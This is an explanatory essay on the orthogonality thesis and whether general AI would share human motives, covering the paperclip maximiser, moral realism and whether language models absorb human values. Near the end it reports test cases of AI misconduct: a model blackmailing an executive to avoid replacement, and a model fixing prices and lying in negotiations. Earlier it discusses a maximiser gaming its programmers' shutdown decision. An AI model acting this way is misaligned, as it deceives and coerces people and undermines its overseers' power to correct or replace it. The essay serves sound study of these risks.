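# Must artificial general intelligence share human motives, and could it regard humanity as a disease?

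## What is being claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and carry out about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a human can. People have worried about what such a machine would do for nearly as long as computers have existed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

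Two claims come up often in that discussion. The first is that a machine can be generally intelligent without wanting what humans want. It might have no fear of death, no affection and no pride, and use its intelligence for something no person would care about. The second is that such a machine might regard humanity as a disease to be removed, an idea many people know from a line in the film *The Matrix*.

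Whether the first claim is true affects what the second could mean. When people call a group a disease, they draw on human motives such as disgust at infection, loyalty to their own side, and anger at those who do harm. If every AGI had to share human motives, it would have these too, along with the affection and fellow feeling that usually restrain them. If an AGI need not share human motives, we can't assume it would feel disgust, contempt, or affection for humanity, and any danger might come from something other than disgust or contempt.

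### General intelligence, motives and goals

Researchers disagree about what should count as general. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) count a system as an AGI if it can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both versatility (how many kinds of thinking it can do) and proficiency (how well it does each). They test for this with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. A calculator is better than an accountant at long division but can do little else, while the accountant can also learn to drive, follow a new tax law and work out why a friend has stopped calling. "General" refers to that range of abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also requires a general system to have some understanding of its own thinking, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification. A body would let such a system do more, but it can count as general without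 one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to all such definitions on the grounds that human thought is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it proves nothing about generality. That may be right, but it is mostly an objection to the label, and a machine as versatile as a person raises the same question about motives whatever it is called.

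None of these tests measures what a system is trying to bring about. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the well-educated-adult definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether performing well when prompted is enough. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps its owner acquire other capacities. It let humans invent clothing, shelter, farming and navigation. Because general intelligence can serve so many goals, having it does not obviously determine which goals a system pursues.

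So motives need a definition of their own. A motive is whatever in a system makes it favour some outcomes or actions over others, with no assumption that the system feels anything. A satnav set to avoid toll roads favours some routes over others. The setting is a motive in this thin sense, though nobody supposes that the satnav minds paying. (Human motives usually come with feelings attached, which is why the thin sense takes some getting used to.)

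A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Most parents want their children to be well for its own sake, but they save money in order to use it for something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will*. People file them to avoid trouble, yet nobody would normally say that humans have a drive to fill in tax forms.

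The distinction matters for machines because the same behaviour can come from either kind of goal. A person who runs from a fire wants, among other things, to go on living. A machine might place no value on its own existence and protect its power supply only because it cannot finish its task without power. The task could be an alien goal, meaning a final goal that no ordinary human would have. One of Bostrom's examples is counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

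### The motives humans inherited

Humans are born with many final goals that they did not choose. In *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) identified the kinds of problem that the human way of life poses and proposed fifteen motives, one for each kind. In *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) surveyed 15,915 people about a shorter set and described how each motive probably helped our ancestors. Seven motives matter most for the two claims.

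- Hunger sends an animal looking for food before its reserves run out. Securing resources is one of three basic tasks that *Compassion*, a review of the evolution of caring, assigns to all living things (the others are avoiding harm, and resting when it is safe to).
- Fear keeps people away from attackers and accidents. Archaeological and anthropological studies suggest that killings and assaults were many times more common in ancestral societies than they are in modern ones.
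- Care for offspring kept children alive. Human babies are helpless, and they benefited greatly from the food and protection that two parents could provide.
- Status, meaning the respect of others, probably brought better access to resources and to desirable mates.
- Loyalty made cooperation possible. Pick and colleagues cite evidence that people in ancestral conditions could not have gathered enough calories for themselves and their children without alliances to share the risk. Groups also competed, and according to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* those with loyal members were likelier to succeed.
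- Resentment made people costly to exploit. A victim who hits back cuts the exploiter's gains and may turn them into losses, as *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* explains. Anger may also have worked as a form of bargaining, a demand for better treatment, on the theory in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*.
- Disgust protects against infection. Contagious illness killed a substantial share of infants in ancestral times, and many adults, and crowding after the start of agriculture made this worse.

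People can have a motive without caring about the advantage that made it spread. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) let people pay to punish someone who had broken a social norm. The offender would never learn of the punishment, so it could not deter anyone. Victims and uninvolved observers still frequently paid. The desire for payback probably spread because it discouraged exploitation, but these people wanted payback for its own sake.

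The list is rough, and psychologists have not agreed on how many human motives there are. When Aunger and colleagues tested their fifteen-motive model on the answers of 510 people in the United Kingdom, it fitted badly (0.317 on an index where they required at least 0.9), and their revised version had fourteen motives, without comfort. Explanations of how these motives helped our ancestors are also hard to test directly. But the argument about AGI doesn't depend on a correct list, only on the observation that these motives suit an animal that can starve, catch infections and bleed, that raises helpless young, and that depends on its neighbours.

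Many of the brain systems behind human motives are older than humanity. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) draws on a book by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems common to mammals (seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play) and locate their foundations in circuits beneath the cortex. A computer program starts with no such circuits. Bostrom compares an artificial mind with an intelligent alien. The alien would at least have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators and its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

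### How present systems are made

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built around large language models, whose behaviour programmers do not write line by line. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of building one, called pre-training, a program feeds the model text, mostly written by humans, and the model assigns a probability to each word fragment that might come next. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a court ruling or a villain's speech.

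Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scorer (a person, another model or an automatic check) gives each attempt a number, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied at this stage. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run it in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. In February 2026, the report said that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would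 take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but still failed at some tasks that look simple. Newer models can complete coding tasks well over half an hour long.

### Understanding people and wanting what they want

A system that has learned from so much human writing can sound human without wanting what humans want. Similarly, a skilled con artist understands loneliness, trust and hope about as well as anyone, but uses that understanding to empty his victim's bank account.

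In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the distinction to language models. A model has to grasp concepts like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in training, but it can grasp them without caring about them. Carlsmith thinks that learning the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape the system's motivations. That is a claim about how training tends to go, and it needs separate evidence.

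Carlsmith thinks a system might also work in very strange ways inside and still behave acceptably in practice. He bases this on image classifiers, which sort pictures by methods that differ from human sight. Small alterations that would fool no person can fool them, but they still get enough pictures right to be useful.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human feelings, motives or traits to something that may lack them. Bostrom's everyday example is "My car really didn't want to start this morning." He takes another from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed the alien would too, without asking why a giant insect would be attracted to a human.

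Sarma and Hay observe that people who expect an arbitrary AI to resemble humans almost always expect it to be malevolent as well. Assuming that any sufficiently clever machine will be kind is also anthropomorphism, and each side in the debate over AI risk accuses the other of it. For a hypothetical AGI modelled on the brain, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats good social motives as something that programmers would have to write code for, and what code would do it is an unsolved problem. It is an error to assume without checking that a machine has a human-like motive, but reporting such a motive after checking and finding it is not anthropomorphism.

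### Possible, likely, hostile

People often confuse three questions about AGI: whether an AGI with non-human motives is possible, whether it is likely, and whether it would turn against people. Answering one does not answer the other two.

Claims about what is possible depend mostly on conceptual argument. One example is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that logical possibility does not make it easy in practice to give a machine a chosen goal.

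How likely an AI is to have particular motives depends on what engineers build and how they train it. A chess program that plays to lose is easy to write, for example, but hardly anyone writes one. Reasoning about the space of possible minds cannot settle what motives a language model will get from pre-training on human text and then reinforcement learning on scored tasks. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that current systems, if they have motives at all, have strange ones. He also notes that their misbehaviour up to late 2025 had mostly served aims a human could recognise, such as completing the task.

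A system with strange motives would not necessarily turn against people. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of a system that wants its grader to assign it a high score. No ordinary person has that as a life's ambition, but developers could satisfy it using almost no resources. Human motives don't guarantee safety either, since people moved by loyalty, status and resentment have carried out massacres. Anyone arguing that an AGI would be hostile has to say what it wants, how people stand in the way of it, and what would stop it from acting.

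The disease claim is narrower than a claim of hostility. A system could harm people because they were in its way or because someone had ordered it to. The disease claim is that the system would act on a judgement that humanity itself is harmful and should be removed.

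## The argument that a general intelligence could have almost any goal

The idea behind Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is much older than computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume argued that reason is the slave of the passions. Reasoning can show people how to get what they want, but it cannot by itself give them a new want. Hume thought that even a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratch on his finger has not reasoned badly.

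Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, apply this argument to machines. They expect an AGI to use its intelligence to achieve its goals, and not to conclude that its goals are pointless. Designers will have to give it good goals, because these won't appear by themselves as the system gets smarter.

Hume is the source of two ideas that are easily confused. The first is that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. Nobody can get from "it is sunny" to "I ought to go outside" without adding something like "it is better to be warm than cold", which is already a claim about what is better. Hume also held that a belief, even one about what would be good to do, never moves anyone to act unless some desire goes with it. Bostrom draws on this second idea because it answers the obvious objection that a clever enough machine would come to believe the right things,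 and that those beliefs would make it behave well.

### The premises

Bostrom starts by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, whatever the ends are. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, Armstrong (2013) thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, since "intelligence" carries too many associations. He is concerned with whether an agent can reach its goals in general situations. He counts an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens to it has making ice cream as one of its goals.

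Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, observes that defining intelligence to exclude a machine that spends eternity counting sand would not make the machine any less powerful. People would face the same problem whatever they called it. The broader definition, which includes such a machine, arguably leaves out part of what people mean by the word. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and it does sound odd to praise the intelligence of something that only counts sand.

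The next premise is that an agent's skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals it has. Arbital supports this with a thought experiment in which an alien credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip anyone makes. People would have no special trouble working out what to do. They would buy steel, build factories, and keep eating, because they would make fewer paperclips if they starved. Their planning would come down to factual questions about how many paperclips each policy would produce. A machine that made paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, and there is no obvious reason it would answer them less well.

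A machine whose goal is to make paperclips need not have a handicap, such as too little curiosity to study electromagnetism. If studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about how to make paperclips, and a machine that was good at making them would discover it.

Armstrong also offers evidence from humans: great scientists have been humanitarian (Darwin), vindictive (Newton) and commercially belligerent (Edison), and a few did real evil. He takes this only as a hint, which is about right, because these people all had human brains and upbringings, and we can learn little from their differences about how far minds could differ.

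The last premise, over which nearly all the serious disagreement arises, is that nothing else about being intelligent fixes the goal either. Hume's theory of motivation would settle it, but many philosophers reject that theory, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could hold without it. Even if some beliefs motivate people on their own, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them. An agent might also be as intelligent as you like without ever forming those beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire, but which still searches effectively for ways to reach some outcome.

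The thesis has some exceptions, which is why Bostrom's wording includes "more or less", but none of them makes a machine more likely to care about people. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to look up.

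### The formal version

Reinforcement learning has a standard formula for what an ideal agent does:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

The symbol $\pi$ (pi) stands for a policy, a complete rule for what to do in any situation the agent might meet. The reward $r_t$ is a number the agent receives at time step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. The sign $\sum$ adds up the discounted rewards over all time steps. Because the agent doesn't know what will happen, $\mathbb{E}$ averages that total over all possible futures, weighted by how likely each is if the agent follows the policy. $\arg\max$ picks the policy with the highest average, which is called $\pi^{*}$.

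To work out $\mathbb{E}$, an agent needs everything it knows about physics, markets, people and so on, and to carry out $\arg\max$ it needs to be good at search. The agent's goal enters only through $r$ and, strictly, $\gamma$, since how much to care about next year compared with today is also a question about what one wants. You can replace one set of rewards with another without changing anything else, and you still have the formula for an ideal agent.

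The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Armstrong describes it as the best possible maximiser of a reward signal, up to a constant, and it works for any signal. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer, however powerful, could run it exactly. Computable approximations exist but need enormous amounts of computing power.

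Nobody can build AIXI, but the fact that its reward can be chosen freely still matters for one purpose. Some people claim that any mind good enough at achieving things would have to end up valuing life or pursuing its own survival for its own sake. Because that claim covers every possible mind, an imaginary agent is enough to refute it.

A machine with limited time and memory might not be able to pursue every goal equally well, because it has to take shortcuts, and the good shortcuts might only work with some goals. Arbital replies that someone who believes this has to explain why efficient shortcuts should exist for the question "Which policies protect all sapient life?" and not for the question "Which policies lead to the most paperclips?" That is a fair challenge, though it isn't a proof. Arbital also concedes that AIXI's range of possible goals is narrower than it looks. A computable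 version of AIXI can only have goals about its own input, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rebuild it to have goals about, say, the number of large diamonds in the world. If a counter that registers paperclips supplied the reward, such an agent would maximise the reading on the counter.

Armstrong uses another thought experiment to try to extend the argument from ideal agents to real ones. An AIXI-like agent, with impossible resources, has to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the agent's goal as well as possible. If it succeeds, a real machine with that goal can exist, even though the designer can't. Someone who thinks no such machine is possible would have to say that the designer must fail, and that a whole society must also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive. Both claims seem very hard to believe about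 a goal as ordinary as making paperclips.

### One planner, several goals

Suppose, for example, that a planner controls a factory and a clinic that share a budget. It has come up with three plans and forecast the results of each.

| Plan | Paperclips made | Patients cured |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 10 |

The planner scores each plan and picks the one with the highest score. It picks plan A if the score is the number of paperclips, and plan B if the score is the number of patients cured. Suppose the goal is instead to cure as many patients as possible while making at least 50 paperclips. Plan B no longer qualifies, so the planner picks plan C. In every case it had the same three plans, made the same six forecasts and ran the same comparison. A planner that chose A to maximize paperclips would predict the same number of cures from each plan as a planner that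 maximizes cures. Its choice wouldn't rest on a medical mistake, so better medical knowledge wouldn't change it.

A planner with the goal of curing as few patients as possible would also pick A. Someone who saw only that choice could not tell whether the planner was working against the patients or was indifferent to them.

A real planner cannot examine every possible plan, so it has to choose which plans to consider and which facts to look up, and its goal affects those choices. A planner whose goal is to make paperclips will spend its time on metallurgy, and after ten years it will know much less medicine than a planner whose goal requires medicine. The claim still holds for ability, because the same methods of forecasting and search would serve either goal, and the paperclip planner could learn medicine if that would help it make paperclips.

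Armstrong makes a related argument about an Oracle, his term for a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A much less intelligent machine with some goal could be connected to an Oracle, ask it what each possible action would lead to, and choose the action that best serves the goal. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with that goal. So if only machines with certain goals could be superintelligent, it would have to be impossible to build an Oracle. That would be strange, since any superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its own actions.

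The paperclip maximiser, probably the most famous thought experiment in the field, is the paperclip planner without the limits. Bostrom's version has a single final goal, to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the whole region of space and time it could ever affect. In the usual telling, it becomes superintelligent and turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because they are made of usable atoms. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, invite the reader to imagine pleading with it. You could persuade it to spare you only by showing that this would lead to more paperclips, because its decision to kill you does not rest on a mistake, such as an error in arithmetic, that you could point out.

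The goal in this story is silly on purpose, though people sometimes take the story as a literal forecast and find it absurd. Nobody could think paperclips worth a human life, so the reader can't suppose that the machine has found something valuable. The machine never works out what the people it takes apart are worth, because the answer would not affect the number of paperclips. As Arbital points out, this means it does not have a low opinion of them.

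### Possible, no harder to build, likely

So far the argument is about what could exist. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, at least one possible agent pursues paperclips, or any other goal that is feasible to pursue. In the strong form, this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Some goals are too hard for anyone, whatever the pay, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But if people could pursue a goal when paid enough, a machine with that final goal could do at least as well.

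Neither form establishes how likely such a machine is, so someone could accept both and still think that nearly all real AGIs will be friendly.

 

The weak form requires only that each goal have one possible design, which is very hard to deny. The strong form is more doubtful. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a system gains efficiency by specialising in patterns that keep recurring, so a fully general system, whose goals and abilities separate cleanly, would be too inefficient to be practical. Real designs would fall somewhere between full separation and none. For example, much of a chess engine's skill is useful only for chess.

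The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different doubt in comments on the Arbital article. He called 99 per cent confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy" if the thesis covers efficient machines. He suggested that only some goals might stay stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself, such as goals about its own sensory input, because training can adequately supervise only those. This would be bad news, because Christiano thinks that if some goals are unreachable, human values are more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips.

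Miller and colleagues use the name "strong thesis" for a different claim, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. In 2020 they offered a counterexample, in which a paperclip maximiser is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. It would like to promise to look after their welfare, but they know it would break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change. This serves its original goal, because it will make more paperclips if it stays switched on. A less intelligent machine would not have thought of this, so in this environment the machine's goal depends on its intelligence.

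The counterexample works only where other agents are powerful enough to matter and can see at least part of the machine's goal. Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to a machine far more powerful than everyone around it. They expect that many equally matched machines competing to survive would all end up with nearly the same goal, one suited to bargaining and survival. That goal would not necessarily include people.

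Critics charge that writers on AI risk slide from claiming that an AGI with alien goals is possible to claiming that it is likely. The wording of the original papers makes this easy, because "orthogonal" can suggest "uncorrelated", and Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" could mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that all of them are about equally probable. A friendly goal would be very unlikely if goals were drawn at random from all possible goals, but they aren't. Armstrong himself writes that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific aims, and that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

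Bostrom claims that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible if a programmer writes the goal directly into the machine. Programmers don't give language models goals this way, so the claim needs separate evidence for present systems.

### Would it see that paperclips are pointless?

Many people's first reaction to the paperclip maximiser is that anything so clever would surely notice how stupid its goal was. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this reaction into a careful argument. They start with the usual argument that AI threatens human survival, which has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both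 premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

Müller and Cannon argue that the premise about goals is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, but that the premise about losing control is about general intelligence, which is what humans have, only more of it. Humans can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could wonder whether that was any way to live, and change. A superintelligence that outdoes humans at everything could presumably do the same. Müller and Cannon also ask how a machine with only instrumental intelligence would become a threat to anyone, given that a superhuman chess program knows nothing beyond the board.

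The question about chess is the weaker part. An agent could have a very wide range of practical abilities without revising its final goal, and that range would make it dangerous. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen would disagree, since he holds that real intelligence cannot be separated from values. The question about reflection needs a fuller answer.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but doubts that it would change them. To decide whether ecosystem preservation is a better goal than paperclips, a machine needs a standard for comparing them. Until it changes its goal, its standard is still paperclips, and by that standard switching is usually a terrible idea. The planner with the factory and the clinic would treat "start caring about patients instead"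 as plan D and give it a low score. Arbital makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can foresee the killings and opposes them.

Häggström gives an example of the kind of exception that Miller and colleagues describe. A stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees for the sake of the paperclips.

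Müller and Cannon also give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never think that killing everyone is bad. Häggström answers that it could certainly consider the thought, but whether it would accept it depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false, and intelligence makes the machine less likely to believe false things. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the thought may well be true and the machine may well know it, but it would have no reason to care.

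Häggström admits that this reply has a weakness. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view, he answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. His answer assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal of this sort, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in the journal *Analysis*, Dung distinguishes being good at moral reasoning from being motivated by it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and correctly answer every question about what it ought to do. The orthogonality thesis allows this because it concerns the machine's goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could know what it ought to do without being motivated to do it.

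But people seem to change their final goals, so a machine might too. Dung suggests that the real final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. A hunger striker refuses food but still feels hungry. Dung also suggests that AI systems may differ from humans here, since training can set a system's goals without involving its own reasoning.

Dung also discusses a more modest claim by the philosopher Peter Railton, which is harder to dismiss. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a machine that became highly intelligent might become morally responsive by default, and removing that responsiveness might damage the rest of its mind. Railton's claim is compatible with the weak form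 of the thesis, since an amoral superintelligence could still exist, but it would make one less likely. Dung's distinction between knowing and caring doesn't rule out this claim, and whether it holds for machines is an empirical question.

### What moral realism would have to add

The most ambitious form of the objection relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If there are moral truths, the argument goes, a mind far more intelligent than any human should discover them, just as it would discover mathematical truths. It would be odd for a machine to master calculus, law and military strategy but be unable to reason about value. Humans evolved to reproduce, yet they used their general reasoning to arrive at moral views that don't help them reproduce.

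Realists often add an example from Derek Parfit, which Bostrom also discusses. A man cares about his future pains normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He isn't confused about anything, and when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, and it is hard to disagree. Realists conclude that a sufficiently rational mind would drop it, and would drop the goal of making paperclips for the same reason.

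Bostrom can accept that the man is irrational. The man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, by comparing surgeons, negotiating the price and booking the operation for a Tuesday. If full rationality requires more than this skill, a machine might have the skill without being fully rational. The realist has to show that the skill always comes with full rationality, and the example doesn't show that.

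Häggström spells out what it would take. There must be objective moral truths. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what they are, which is not obvious, since a false moral view can be perfectly coherent and very clever philosophers disagree. And any such agent that knows them must be compelled to act on them. Without the last condition the machine could reach the correct moral theory, find it interesting, and go on making paperclips. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and is sceptical of it, though he doesn't give it a probability of zero. (Even then, the moral truth would have to favour keeping humans around.)

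Moral internalism is the view that moral judgement motivates. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two answers were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both views. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism.

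Even people who hold both views mostly don't hold the version the objection requires. Many internalists say only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others say that the motivation exists but stronger motives can override it. Dung therefore grants the strongest version for the sake of argument: necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.

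Even if genuine moral judgements always motivate, as strong internalists believe, a machine could give correct answers to moral questions and still kill people. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that he is using moral words without quite meaning them, and so isn't making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips.

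So the objection needs a much stronger premise than most internalists accept, namely that the moral truth would motivate any mind able to predict and plan as well as a superintelligence. Arbital calls this "universalist moral internalism". Some philosophers have tried to reach the same conclusion from consistency alone. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that any agent contradicts itself unless it respects the rights of all other agents to freedom and well-being. But it is hard to say where the paperclip maximiser contradicts itself, since it doesn't claim any rights and only works out which actions lead to more paperclips.

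Dung thinks that anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis needs a different argument, one showing that a system can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Current training methods give some evidence against this, because developers can train a system with more or less any reward, provided that the reward isn't too rare for the system to learn from. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by circling endlessly, which serves about as little purpose as making paperclips. But video games test a narrow range of abilities, and nobody has shown that training on an arbitrary reward could produce the full human range. If a machine could learn to understand people only by coming to share some of their concerns, it couldn't combine that understanding with just any goal.

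## Whether a machine that learns from humans acquires human motives

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor observes that even if an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, some combinations of intelligence and goals may be much more natural than others. Language models learn most of what they know from human writing, so human motives are an obvious candidate for their natural goals.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values evolved to keep living things alive, and that language models have no drive to survive. In his view, they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and they need those values because an intelligence without any could not tell what is relevant. He concludes that nobody should worry about present models wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others, so each needs checking separately.

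### Values that keep a body alive

Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, meaning criteria that consistently favour some options over others. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself out of food, water and energy, and it dies if it stops. Natural selection removes organisms that choose badly, so the survivors have mechanisms that reject bad choices in advance. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it gets scarcer. Humans have many such mechanisms, from pain receptors to a sense of fairness, and Heylighen stresses that nothing in the brain adds them up into a single score.

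This is a reasonable account of where human values came from, and it fits inherited motives such as hunger, fear and disgust, but it does not rule out other sources of values. Heylighen's own definition requires only consistent preferences, and he accepts that language models have "acquired preferences". Those preferences are motives by that minimal definition, and a machine acting on them could do a lot of harm.

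Heylighen next argues that a language model does not maintain itself. It produces answers for people and takes its goals from their prompts. If the electricity failed, the model would stop, and data centre staff would have to restart it. Developers and customers keep the models that are useful to them, which pushes models to please people, sometimes to the point of flattery. Heylighen thinks the desire to dominate belongs to creatures whose ancestors competed for resources, and he sees nothing in AI training that would produce it.

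Heylighen is right that nobody has bred language models for survival. But a system could protect itself without a survival drive, either as an instrumental goal or because it has learned from human writing how people behave when their lives are at stake. The second possibility follows from his claim that models absorb human values. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant. It learned from the emails that a new AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs.

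Heylighen also describes models as inactive between one input and the next. That description fits a chatbot, but an agent can work for hours without a new prompt, using the written record of the task to keep track of its plans. The user still supplies the overall goal, but the agent has to choose many more of the steps. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations when instructed to run a simulated business for maximum profit. People do these things too, so the behavior is consistent with the idea that models learn from humans, but it counts against the idea that what they learn will keep their methods decent.

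Training by reward is harder to fit into Heylighen's picture. He compares reinforcement learning with natural selection because it strengthens successful responses and weakens the rest. When human raters give the scores, the training does select for pleasing people, as he says. But when an automatic test scores a coding agent, the training favours whatever passes the test, which could include stubbornness or a readiness to get round obstacles. These traits fall well short of a drive to survive, since an agent gains nothing in training by staying switched on after its task is over. Still, "selected for being useful to users" describes such an agent only roughly.

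### Values absorbed from text

Heylighen points out that most authors write for readers with ordinary moral views, so the words that are highly probable in a language model tend to agree with those views. A model completing "Killing innocent people is" will probably continue with something like "morally wrong" and practically never with "a type of motor sport". Training on human feedback strengthens this tendency. A model asked to maximise paperclip production will therefore make suggestions about machinery and materials, and Heylighen puts the probability that it suggests using human flesh at zero.

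Heylighen's estimate of zero is too low. Crime novels, trial reports and histories of war are full of plans for murder or theft, though he thinks the training text is very unlikely to include them. A model that can continue those texts has learned a good deal about revenge and ambition as well as kindness. Heylighen makes an exception for commentary on the paperclip story itself, and there has already been such a case. Claude Opus 4 claimed a secret goal of making paperclips after researchers wrote the opening words of its reasoning. Human text contains nearly every value that humans have held, and which of them a model acts on depends on the prompt and on later training.

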